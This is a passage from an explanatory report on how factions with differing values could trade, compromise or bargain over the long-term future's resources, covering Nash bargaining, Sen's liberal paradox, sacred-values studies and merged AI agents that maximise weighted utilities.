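With these figures, fifty factions would do much worse with a single shared good than with an even split. They would do best in five groups of ten, each with its own hybrid good. Factions can also gain by pooling resources for goods that everyone values only a little, but then each faction has a reason to let the others contribute.

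Small factions have the most to gain. Forethought considers a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds, while most people care little about it but could improve it at little loss to themselves. Suppose the minority has 1% of all resources and the majority has 99%. The minority gives the majority its 1%, and in return the majority treats all its digital minds well, which reduces the value it gets from each unit of resources by 0.1%. The majority ends up with 99.9% of its maximum instead of 99%. If this future is 30% as good for the minority as its own ideal, the minority gets thirty times the value it would have gotten from using its 1% itself.

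Forethought nevertheless doubts that factions with linear preferences will often find good hybrids, because the best use of resources on each view may be very particular. According to a note in its *Better Futures*, the value of different experiences per unit of resources probably varies so widely that the vast majority are less than half as good as the best. An experience that one faction chose for its own reasons would therefore probably fall below the 0.5 that an equal partner needs from an all-hybrid future. The factions could search for experiences that score well on both views, but there may not be any.

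Better technology can even end a trade that used to work. Suppose the faction that wants bliss discovers a mind that can only feel pleasure and needs just 30 units of energy. A blissful and wise mind still takes 140 units, so its *h* for that faction falls to 30/140, or 0.21. The other faction's *h* is still 0.71, so the sum is now about 0.93, and the two factions do better apart.

### When values are almost the same

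Factions with similar values may have the least to offer each other. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think that worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Claudia could probably do more for each other than Annie and Bob could, because worshippers can also look after a forest, whereas Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once.

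Even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are happiest, or about what size and type of brain produces the most happiness for a given amount of energy. Each would then want to turn the same matter into something the other considers nearly worthless.

The gains from trade depend on how much each side values the other's favourite. If each utilitarian thought the other's preferred experience 95% as good as their own, an even split would already give each of them 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 97.5% of their maximum. They would gain little from trade because they would disagree about so little. Annie and Bob also have little to gain, but an even split gives each of them only half of what they want.

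Pelc imagines a population in which each person cares intensely about one issue and is indifferent to the rest. A vegetarian could agree to use only open-source software if a software campaigner agreed to stop eating meat. With enough such deals, Pelc argues, these people could do as well as a population that agreed about everything. They would reach the *n*-fold ceiling because their diets do not interfere with their choice of software. This would not work for causes that all needed the same money. Pelc also argues that such trades become rarer as a society polarises, because views on more and more issues line up with the division between the parties.

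### After the last trade

Opportunities for trade could eventually run out. Suppose factions have divided up all the matter within reach, discovered every technology and made every exchange that benefits both sides. They might reach this point early, through contracts that cover the rest of time, or only after billions of years. They would then be on the Pareto frontier, where one faction can gain only at another's expense. On a pessimistic view, this makes the far future more hostile than the present, because factions can compete only over who has what.

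Economists would normally count this as a success. Goldstein and Salib rely on a theorem that competitive markets produce this result under ideal conditions. A companion theorem implies that a different starting distribution can lead to a different point on the frontier, so factions may still wish they had started with more.

But having nothing left to trade is not in itself a reason to fight, because the trades already made leave both factions with more to lose. Before the two factions exchanged planets for black holes, each had 50. If a war destroyed nothing and the loser got nothing, either would have gained by attacking whenever its chance of winning was above 50%. After the exchange each has 80, so either would gain by attacking only if its chance of winning was above 80%.

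Annie and Bob never had anything to trade, so they are unaffected when others run out of trades. Like any equal rivals with linear returns, they still do better with an even split than with a destructive war.

However, the end of trade removes one reason to behave well. Victoria and Paul each have a reason to keep their promise because the other can stop at any time. A faction that has already received all the planets loses no future trade if it then tries to take the black holes back. A shared society of blissful and wise minds gives both sides a more lasting reason for peace, since a war could interrupt something they both still benefit from. An exchange may also change who would win a war. If black holes can power weapons that give their owner a better than 80% chance of victory, the faction that wants planets would be unwise to give up its black holes.

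## When factions care what others do with their share

The factions that exchanged planets for black holes could then ignore each other, because neither minded what the other did with its half. The animal welfarists and the deep ecologists could not ignore each other after such a trade, because each cares what happens everywhere.

A simple model, with figures calculated for this report, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two factions have linear returns to resources, and each also dislikes what the other does with its share. If a faction uses a share *a* of the universe and its rival uses a share *b*, the faction gets a value of *a* − *kb*, where *k* is its loss from each unit its rival uses divided by its gain from each unit it uses itself. Unused resources are worth nothing to either faction.

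| *k* | Total victory | Equal split | Total defeat | War at even odds that destroys a tenth of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.45 |

At *k* = 0, a border resolves the conflict because neither faction cares what is on the other side. At *k* = 0.5, both still prefer an equal split to war, but they gain only half as much from avoiding war as they do at *k* = 0. At *k* = 1, their two values always add up to zero, so any change that helps one hurts the other equally. Tomasik excludes such exactly opposed interests when he argues that factions can usually gain from compromise.

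When *k* is above 1, each faction cares more about keeping resources out of its rival's hands than about having them itself. Both therefore prefer a destructive war to an equal split, and they would do better still by leaving the whole universe unused, which is worth 0 to each. That agreement is hard to keep, because a faction gains 0.5 by using its own half whatever its rival does. At *k* = 2, if both use their halves, each ends up with −0.5 instead of 0.

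Even if the two factions don't mind each other equally, both can gain by leaving some resources unused whenever their two values of *k* multiply to more than 1. For example, suppose one has a *k* of 4 and the other 0.5. If the first leaves three units unused for every one the second does, the first loses 3 and gains 4, while the second loses 1 and gains 1.5.

The model also assumes a faction's dislike grows steadily with the amount of territory its rival uses. Some factions might instead object to a certain kind of world existing anywhere. Suppose a faction values its own share linearly but loses a fixed 0.2 if its rival's kind of world exists. A fight at even odds is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 to it. Under any split, the rival's world exists and the faction loses the 0.2, so it needs 60% of the universe to do as well as by fighting. Two such factions would need 120% between them,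 so no split can give both as much as they expect from fighting. Both would still do better by tossing a coin for the whole universe than by fighting a destructive war.

### The right to decide at home

Liberal societies usually handle such disagreements by letting people decide what happens in their own homes. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that this can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one outcome to another if everyone does. The conflict can arise even if only two people each have the final say over a single choice between two outcomes, such as whether their own walls are pink or white. No rule for making social choices can guarantee that much liberty and also satisfy the Pareto principle for every combination of preferences people might have.

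Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Mr. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Mr. Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than let it go unread. Econlib sets out how these preferences lead society in a circle:

- If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides, and he prefers nobody.
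- If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and he prefers to read it.
- If the choice is between Prude reading it and Lewd reading it, both men prefer that Prude read it.

Society therefore ranks nobody above Prude, Prude above Lewd, and Lewd above nobody. Whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher.

Two factions with a *k* above 1 are in the same position. If each has the right to decide what happens in its own half, each will use that half, although both would prefer the whole universe to be empty.

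One response is to let people's rights prevail and ignore nosy preferences about what others read. This seems reasonable for Prude and Lewd, because reading a book mainly affects the reader. It is less convincing in the welfarists' case, because they object to what happens to the animals in the ecologists' galaxies. Those animals did not choose to live there, so the ecologists can't defend their choice as a private matter.

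Another response is to count how strongly each person feels. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), a reply in the same journal, argued that this could solve the paradox if we can compare strength of preference between people. But an ecologist's and a welfarist's utilities have no common unit. The two also describe the same forest differently, the ecologist as a thriving ecosystem and the welfarist as a place of constant suffering. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle can persist even when the rules allow for such differences in perspective.

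### Paying the other side to change its methods

The economist Ronald Coase suggested a different approach. If people know who has which rights and can bargain easily, the person who suffers from an activity can pay the other to change it. No outsider has to compare their feelings, because each accepts only a deal that they themselves prefer. Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. Both would prefer that to Lewd reading it, although someone would have to make sure that Prude actually read it.

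A faction that dislikes how its rival uses territory may not need the rival to leave that territory empty. Tomasik imagines a robotics company that trains its robots with an algorithm that is very effective but makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the algorithm. After a long fight, the legislature allows the company to use it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. A payment could have a similar effect, for example if the campaigners covered the cost of switching to a slower but painless algorithm.

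In the model, such a transfer can greatly benefit the faction that makes it. Suppose the universe is split evenly, the first faction has a *k* of 2, and the second does not care what the first does. The first gets −0.5 and the second gets 0.5. Now suppose the second could switch to methods that the first does not mind, but doing so would reduce the value of everything it does by a tenth. If the first gives it another 6% of the universe for switching, the second gets 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504, slightly more than before. The first keeps 44% of the universe and no longer objects to what the second does, so it gets 0.44 instead of −0.5. The first faction would gain from this trade at any *k* above 0.12.

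Which faction has to give something up depends on which has the right to decide. If the first faction could forbid the harmful methods, the second would have to offer it something in exchange for permission to use them. Permission would be worth only 0.05 to the second faction, while the harm would be a loss of 1 to the first, so they would not make that deal. The second faction would use harmless methods whichever of them had the right to decide, but if the first had it, the second would bear the 0.05 loss without compensation.

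Compensation works less well when the harmful part is close to what the other side values. If harmless methods reduce the value the second faction gets from its share by 40%, it needs 83% of the universe to do as well as before. The first faction would still prefer the remaining 17% to the original arrangement if *k* is 2, but not if *k* is 0.5. If harmless methods reduce the second faction's value by more than half, even the whole universe would not compensate it. Ecologists who want real predators killing real prey may be in this position, because the suffering is part of what they want to preserve.

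Giving such a faction territory in exchange for leaving other territory empty doesn't help either. It would want a new unit for every unit it left unused, and it would use the new unit in the same way. The faction making the offer would have less territory and just as much to object to. It would need to offer something else that its rival valued but could not use in the same way.

As with Victoria and Paul, the payer must also trust that the other side will keep its word and would not have changed its methods anyway.

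### Rank and spite

If factions want to outrank each other, neither growth nor compensation for changing methods can satisfy them all, because only one can come first. A faction that cares only about rank would rather have two galaxies when its rivals have one each than a billion when a rival has a billion and one. It may therefore oppose growth that would make everyone richer but let a rival overtake it.

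A faction that cares about the size of its lead fits the model above at *k* = 1, because it values its own share minus its rival's. Two such factions can't both increase their leads through trade. If they also want other things, they can sell the top position or draw lots for it, as with any other indivisible prize. They could also compete on different measures, with one having the most galaxies and the other the oldest civilisation, if each cared more about its own measure.

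Spite is a desire for a rival to do badly, whatever the rival is doing. The welfarists are not spiteful, because they would be content if the ecologists switched to painless wildlife and were delighted with it. In the exchange of planets for black holes, each faction's satisfaction rose from 50 to 80. Suppose instead that both factions are spiteful, and each subtracts *m* times its rival's satisfaction from its own. If *m* is 0.5, the exchange raises each faction's total from 25 to 40, so they still trade. If *m* is 1, both totals stay at zero. If *m* is 2, both totals fall from −50 to −80, and the factions refuse a deal that would have given each more of what it otherwise wanted.

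A faction can sometimes still trade with a spiteful partner by taking less of the gain for itself. If only one side is spiteful, with an *m* of 2, it will accept a deal that gives it 30 more and the other side 10 more, because 30 − 2 × 10 is positive, but it will reject any deal in which the other side gains more than half as much as it does.

### Values that people refuse to sell

A payment can also fail because the offer itself offends people. Psychologists call a value sacred when someone refuses to trade it for material benefits, however large. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied such values among 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half the students identified with the militant groups Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

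All the participants opposed the compromises in the study, but some, classed as moral absolutists, ruled them out no matter how much their people would benefit. The absolutists were the 46% of settlers who would never give up any of the Land of Israel, the 54% of students who treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred, and the roughly 80% of refugees who would never compromise on the right of return.

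The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them saw only the basic compromise, a third saw it with an added material benefit, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. These are some of the deals:

| Participants | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to the right of return |
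| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return and get a state | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem and get a state | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

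Participants who were not absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violence when the deal included a material benefit, as bargaining theory predicts. The absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by about 48%, and the odds of strong support for violence among the settlers by about 75%. Among the refugees, they cut the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by about 48%. The concessions changed little in practice. In the settlers' deal, for example, the Palestinians gave up a claim that was already useless because the deal had Israel taking in no refugees. The concessions also did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

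Some political leaders spoke in similar terms. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

But the deals were hypothetical, and people angered by one in a survey might still accept it as a real treaty. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily.

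Later studies have had mixed results. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of 1,418 Iranians, who read about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Some participants also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. About 14% regarded nuclear energy as sacred. Adding either the money or the threat made this group approve of the deal less and predict more public anger. The effect on approval was only just significant, even on a one-tailed test.

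In a parallel experiment about nuclear weapons, neither the money nor the sanctions backfired. Only 75 of its 579 participants regarded the weapons as sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference between the two experiments was also not statistically significant. Iran's nuclear program was fairly recent, which suggests that people can come to treat something as sacred even if it doesn't have centuries of history.

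The clearest failure to replicate comes from Northern Ireland and appears in *Ritual Participation, Sacred Values, Violence and Intergroup Conflict* (Sousa 2018), a report to the US Air Force, which funded the research. The study presented similar deals to 972 people, mostly from strongly sectarian communities. About two-thirds regarded the disputed issue as sacred, but offers of money did not backfire. On a scale from 1 to 9, unionists who held their flag sacred rated the justification for violence at 7.8 for the basic deal, 8 with money and 7.8 with a symbolic concession. Sousa suggests that the effect appears only where violence is still widespread. The scores were also so high that money could not have raised them much. But they had plenty of room to fall, and the symbolic concession did not lower them.

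A deal may still be possible when some people are absolutists. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) reports a 2022 survey in which 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis ranked possible peace deals. Each deal either kept or changed the current arrangements on each of eight issues, including Jerusalem and access to holy sites, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The paper estimates that, on average, both populations preferred 55 of these to the status quo. But its method assumes that people will trade any issue against any other, which absolutists refuse to do. An average can also hide a minority who would fight to stop a deal. The survey predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed.

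These studies give factions good reason to be careful about offering money for something a rival holds sacred, but they do not show that such offers always backfire. Tomasik notes that people are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another, so factions may need to offer more than money or resources. For example, the welfarists might get further by formally recognising the beauty of wild nature than by offering the ecologists another thousand galaxies.

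### A region for every utopia

Tomasik argues that the universe would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out self-replicating probes to settle it. Each faction could take a different region, or they could all agree on one compromise package for every probe to carry. With a single package, no faction could cheat by settling more than its share. But separate regions would let each faction build its own ideal instead of accepting the same compromise everywhere.

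A more elaborate proposal divides the universe into layers around Earth. The innermost layer would be much like the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people might live for centuries or exist as computer simulations. The most distant galaxies would go to those with the most unusual goals, such as arranging all matter there to produce as much happiness as possible. This extends the trade in which most people take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the rest. It suits people who want familiar surroundings and people who care how much they get but not where it is.

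Some people find others' utopias abhorrent, however far away those utopias are. One person may find the natural world unbearable because of the suffering in it, while another may feel the same way about a world that machines manage down to the last detail.

The best reply is that a faction may object very strongly to something and still lose little by allowing it, if the other side wants only a small amount of it. Suppose the ecologists would be content with Earth, but the welfarists generously let them have the whole Milky Way. Even if the welfarists had a *k* of 1,000, so that each unit the ecologists used took away a thousand times the value the welfarists got from a unit of their own, giving up one galaxy in 20 billion would lose them only a twenty-millionth of the value of total victory. In return, the ecologists could promise not to take wild animals anywhere else, which would be worth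 far more to the welfarists than what they gave up.

This reply does not work if the ecologists want to spread life across the universe, or if the welfarists can't accept even one planet of suffering animals. It also fails when two groups want incompatible things in exactly the same place, because another galaxy can't substitute for that place. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

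Hiding the outer layers from the people in the inner ones would keep them from being upset by what happens there, but it would not give most factions with preferences about the whole universe what they want. These factions want certain things not to happen, whether or not they hear about them. Welfarists who wrongly believed that all animals were happy would be calmer, but some animals would still be unhappy.

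Separate regions protect minorities. Under majority rule, as Forethought points out, a majority could ban things it has little use for but a minority values highly. But complete independence also lets a faction do things in its own region that everyone else finds horrifying. Factions could agree on a short list of acts that nobody may commit anywhere, such as torture, and otherwise leave each other alone. Factions that wanted to ban something else could compensate those that would have to give it up.

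Such a list would be hard to enforce over great distances. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light years across, and Tomasik calculates that a parliament at its centre would need 110 million years to gather representatives from the furthest galaxies and send back its decisions. He also points out that a galaxy that broke the rules could destroy any inspectors it received. Even without deliberate cheating, its inhabitants' values might change over billions of years until they wanted something their ancestors had agreed to ban.

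He suggests settling every galaxy with members of all the factions, in proportion to their overall strength, so that they can watch each other locally. But ecologists and welfarists would then have to keep living side by side, which separate regions were meant to avoid.

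## How the gains from a deal are divided

Whether factions take separate regions or agree on one package for the whole universe, they have to settle how much each gets. What they would get without a deal, called the disagreement point, limits the possible answers. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

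Tomasik also considers a lopsided version of his race, in which the deep ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the animal welfarists have 20%. Without a deal, the ecologists can expect 80 and the welfarists 20. The possible deals lie on the same curve as before, *D* = 100 − *A*²/100. The welfarists will accept no less than 20, which would give the ecologists 96, and the ecologists will accept no less than 80, which would give the welfarists 44.7. The ecologists would now rather fight than accept the deal that gives both sides 61.8.

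### Multiplying the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash chooses one deal from such a range by multiplying the two sides' gains over the disagreement point and picking the deal with the largest product. In the 80–20 case, the product is (*A* − 20) × (*D* − 80), which on the curve equals (*A* − 20) × (20 − *A*²/100). It is about 79 at *A* = 26 and 80 at *A* = 40, and peaks at about 118.5 when *A* = 33.3 and *D* = 88.9. Tomasik's table goes up in steps of two, so he gives the answer as roughly 34 and 88.

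Multiplying may seem arbitrary, but Nash proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions:

- No other available deal would be better for both sides.
- The choice does not depend on the units or the zero point of either side's utility scale.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- If the two sides would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.

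The second condition is essential here because the two sides' utilities have no common unit. Nash describes the third as equal bargaining skill. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the result still follows if the first is replaced by the requirement that both sides do better than they would without a deal.

The proof begins by rescaling each side's gains so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the largest-product deal would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available deals therefore lie within the symmetrical set of all pairs of gains that add up to 2 or less. In that larger set, the first and third conditions require a gain of 1 for each side. By the fourth condition, the two sides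 still choose this deal when the extra options are removed.

The rule also works for linear factions that want the same resources for themselves. Suppose one faction has an 80% chance of winning a war and the other has a 20% chance, and the war would destroy a tenth of all resources. Without a deal, they can expect 72% and 18% of the original resources. The rule splits the 10% saved by peace equally, so they get 77% and 23%. The stronger faction gets the larger share because it could expect more from fighting.

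Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do. One reason to believe it is a model in which two sides take turns proposing how to split a prize, and each refusal shrinks the prize by 1%. A side will accept any offer that matches what it could get by refusing and making the next proposal. The first proposer therefore keeps a share *x* and offers 0.99*x*. The two shares must add up to 1, so *x* is about 50.3%. Kıbrıs reports a general proof that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the loss from each refusal approaches zero. If each refusal instead shrinks the prize by 1% for one side and 2% for the other, the more patient side gets about two-thirds of it.

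### A rival rule

Nash's fourth condition is the most controversial. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with the requirement that new options never leave a side worse off if its opponent's largest possible gain stays the same. The resulting rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the 80–20 case, the ecologists could gain at most 16 and the welfarists at most 24.7, and each side gets about 55% of its maximum.

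The table compares this with two simpler rules (worked out from the same curve):

| Rule | Animal welfarists (*A*) | Deep ecologists (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 80 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Same fraction of the largest possible gain (Kalai and Smorodinsky) | 33.5 | 88.8 |
| Equal gains | 30.6 | 90.6 |
| Largest total | 50 | 75 |

The last two rules treat a point on one side's scale as equal to a point on the other's, and nothing here justifies that. The ecologists would also reject the deal with the largest total, since it gives them less than they expect from fighting. Rachmilevitch (2023) notes that Nash's deal always lies between the deals these two rules produce, as it does in the table.

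Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule pick nearly the same deal on this smooth curve, but they can differ more when some options are removed. If the ecologists learn that some species cannot survive away from Earth, for example, it might turn out that no deal can give them more than 88.9. Nash's rule still picks the same deal, although it is now the best the ecologists could get and the worst the welfarists could get without waste. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives the welfarists 37.2 and the ecologists 86.2. The welfarists could object to Nash's deal because only they are now making a sacrifice. The ecologists could answer that they have lost only options that nobody was going to choose, and should not also get a worse deal because of it.

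Theory does not settle which rule for dividing the gains is right. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could most easily sustain as a norm if its members can break the norm at a cost. Depending on the assumptions, the answer can be Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, or an equal split of the money.

### The price of caution

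Diminishing returns make a faction easier to satisfy, so its rivals can get a larger share. Kıbrıs reports that under both rules, a side gains when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Suppose a linear faction and a square-root faction are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning everything. The linear faction would settle for half the universe instead of taking that chance, and the square-root faction would settle for a quarter. Nash's rule gives the linear faction 63% and the square-root faction 37%.

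A cautious faction therefore has a reason to hide its caution. If each side has to state its own attitude to risk, each does best under Nash's rule by claiming a utility function as close to linear as it plausibly can, whatever the other side claims.

Factions can also lie about how well they would do without a deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the unsolved problems of bargaining over a shared AI. In the 80–20 case, fighting is worth 20 to the welfarists. If they convinced the ecologists that it was worth 30, Nash's rule would give the welfarists 37.7 instead of 33.3. But if the welfarists claimed 40 and the ecologists claimed 90, no deal on the curve would satisfy both claims, and they might fight even though many deals would have been better for both.

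### Merging into one agent

Factions could build one agent to act for all of them instead of bargaining over every planet. Critch imagines two nations building a powerful AI this way because the alternative is an arms race. The simplest such agent maximises a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this design. In the form Critch derives, if the parties have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal only if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some fixed weights.

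The theorem doesn't specify the weights. As Critch notes, an agent that serves one side and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the two sides still have to bargain. In the 80–20 case, a merged agent that maximises 0.4*A* + 0.6*D* reproduces Nash's deal. If the weights matched the odds of victory, the agent would maximise 0.2*A* + 0.8*D* and choose *A* = 12.5, which is less than the welfarists expect from fighting. Equal weights would give the ecologists only 75, also less than they expect from a fight. Both sides prefer the merger to a fight only if the welfarists' weight is between about 0.29 and 0.47.

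People have tried to find weights without bargaining, for example by rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against this because it can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. He prefers to start from a bargaining solution such as Nash's, which parties might also expect each other to choose. According to *Gains from trade*, a forum post about a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, every weighting method the researchers tried had problems.

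Weighted sums are riskiest when two factions have linear returns and want incompatible things. Suppose one faction wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and a merged agent gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and staples 0.49. Every unit of matter is worth slightly more as paperclips, so the agent turns the entire universe into paperclips. With the weights reversed, it would make only staples. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between all splits, including all paperclips and all staples.

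Tomasik considers a case in which the paperclip faction is twice as powerful as the staple faction. He adds the two sides' values, weighted by power at 2 for paperclips and 1 for staples, and suggests that two-thirds of all resources would then go to paperclips. That follows if the factions divide resources in proportion to the weights, but an agent that tried to maximise the weighted sum would make no staples.

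The factions could avoid this by writing the two-thirds split into the agent's instructions, or by having it maximise the product of their gains. They could also draw lots before switching the agent on, with a two-thirds chance that it would work only for paperclips. Nash allowed for such draws, noting that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. The draw has to come first because an agent that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers tossing a coin to doing whatever scores highest.

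### When the factions disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fixed weights also fail when the parties have different beliefs. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

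No robot with fixed weights can do this. Whatever colour it sees, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, splits the cake if her weight is between a third and two-thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds.

Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy must instead multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, and Alice gets the cake. The parties are in effect betting their shares of control on their predictions, since the machine gives more weight to the goals of whoever predicts better.

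Over a long future, such bets could leave one party with almost nothing. Suppose two factions start with equal weights, and one assigns a probability of 60% to each event that later happens while the other assigns 50%. After 25 events, their weights are about 95 to 1. If one faction wants paperclips and the other wants staples, the better forecaster gets everything after the first event. Both would have accepted these terms at the start because each expected its own forecasts to be better, but the loser would later have reason to regret it.

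The result assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch concedes this is unrealistic if Alice knows Bob has seen something she has not, because she should then learn from his opinion. Tomasik expects very rational agents to settle most factual disagreements by treating each other's beliefs as evidence. If he is right, their remaining conflict would be mostly over values, and their weights would stay nearly constant.

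### Before and after the winner is known

The odds of victory affect the division far more than the choice between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The next table applies Nash's rule to the same curve at different odds:

| Welfarists' chance of winning | Animal welfarists (*A*) | Deep ecologists (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| 5% | 14.7 | 97.8 |
| 1% | 6.1 | 99.6 |
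| 0% | 0 | 100 |

A weak faction does surprisingly well in a deal as long as it has some chance of winning. With a 1% chance, the welfarists get six times what they could expect from fighting, because their first few requests take almost nothing from the ecologists. Once they have lost, they have nothing to bargain with, and even a request that would take little from the winner depends on the winner's goodwill.

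Both sides can gain by agreeing before they know how the contest is going. Suppose news is coming that is equally likely to raise the welfarists' chance of winning from 20% to 40% or reduce it to zero. If the factions wait for the news, Nash's rule will give the welfarists either 52.2 or 0, an average of 26.1, and the ecologists an average of 86.4. If they agree now, the welfarists will get 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. Timing makes no such difference to linear factions that want the same resources, because they are indifferent between a gamble and its average.

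Growing movements often want to wait before making a deal. Tomasik thinks the movement to help wild animals could become much larger, so he would not settle early for small concessions. He compares the choice to that of startup founders who receive an offer for their company. In 2010, Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. If both sides foresee a movement's growth, that growth is already part of its current chance of eventual victory, and the movement can demand a matching share now. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly for a faction whose rivals underestimate it.

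An early deal also has to hold after one side wins. If the ecologists win, they will have agreed to 88.9 but could take 100, so the welfarists should discount the promise by the chance that the ecologists will break it.

### Might and fairness

These deals give more to the stronger side, which many people find unjust. Most ideas of democracy would give the two movements an equal say if they had the same number of members, even if the ecologists had more money and better engineers. Wild animals have no chance of winning anything, so no bargaining rule gives them a share unless some faction cares about them.

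Tomasik accepts that such compromises amount to "might makes right" and sees no way around it, because the ecologists would refuse equal terms and the welfarists would then be left with their 20% chance. This argument is sound, but it rules out only deals that are worse for one side than fighting. Power alone does not decide where the welfarists end up between 20 and 44.7, so appeals to fairness could still affect the outcome within that range. The welfarists would not betray their ideals by accepting, since they can still believe that every animal counts equally while signing a treaty that does not treat animals equally.

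A weak faction can also get better terms if it has something to offer. In another of Tomasik's examples, the staple faction has half the power of the paperclip faction but knows how to fit paperclips inside its staples. It would not normally bother, but it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Suppose that every unit of matter made into such staples is also worth half a unit to the paperclip faction. Nash's rule then gives each faction half of all resources. For the paperclip faction, its half plus the paperclips inside the staples is worth 75% of total victory, up from 67% without a deal.

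But if shares depend on strength, every faction has a reason to become stronger before talks begin. In the race between the welfarists and the ecologists, raising the welfarists' chance from 20% to 30% would increase their result under Nash's rule from 33.3 to 43.2 and reduce the ecologists' from 88.9 to 81.4. The ecologists would have good reason to respond, and both sides could spend heavily on weapons they never intend to use. They could try to prevent this by basing the shares on each side's strength at an earlier date. But a faction that had grown much stronger since then would refuse, for the same reason that the ecologists refuse an equal split.

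## Why factions fight when a deal would suit them all

Nash's bargaining rule and the alternatives to it each pick one deal from the range that both sides prefer to fighting. They do not explain why some sides fight even when such a range exists. Bull seals, for example, fight over a harem they could have split.

The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is why two sides fight when a deal would leave both better off. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the war produced and kept what the fighting destroyed. An explanation therefore has to show why they could not find such a deal or could not trust it. It is not enough that each side thought the prize was worth a war, or that no world government was there to stop them.

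### How the cost of war sets the range

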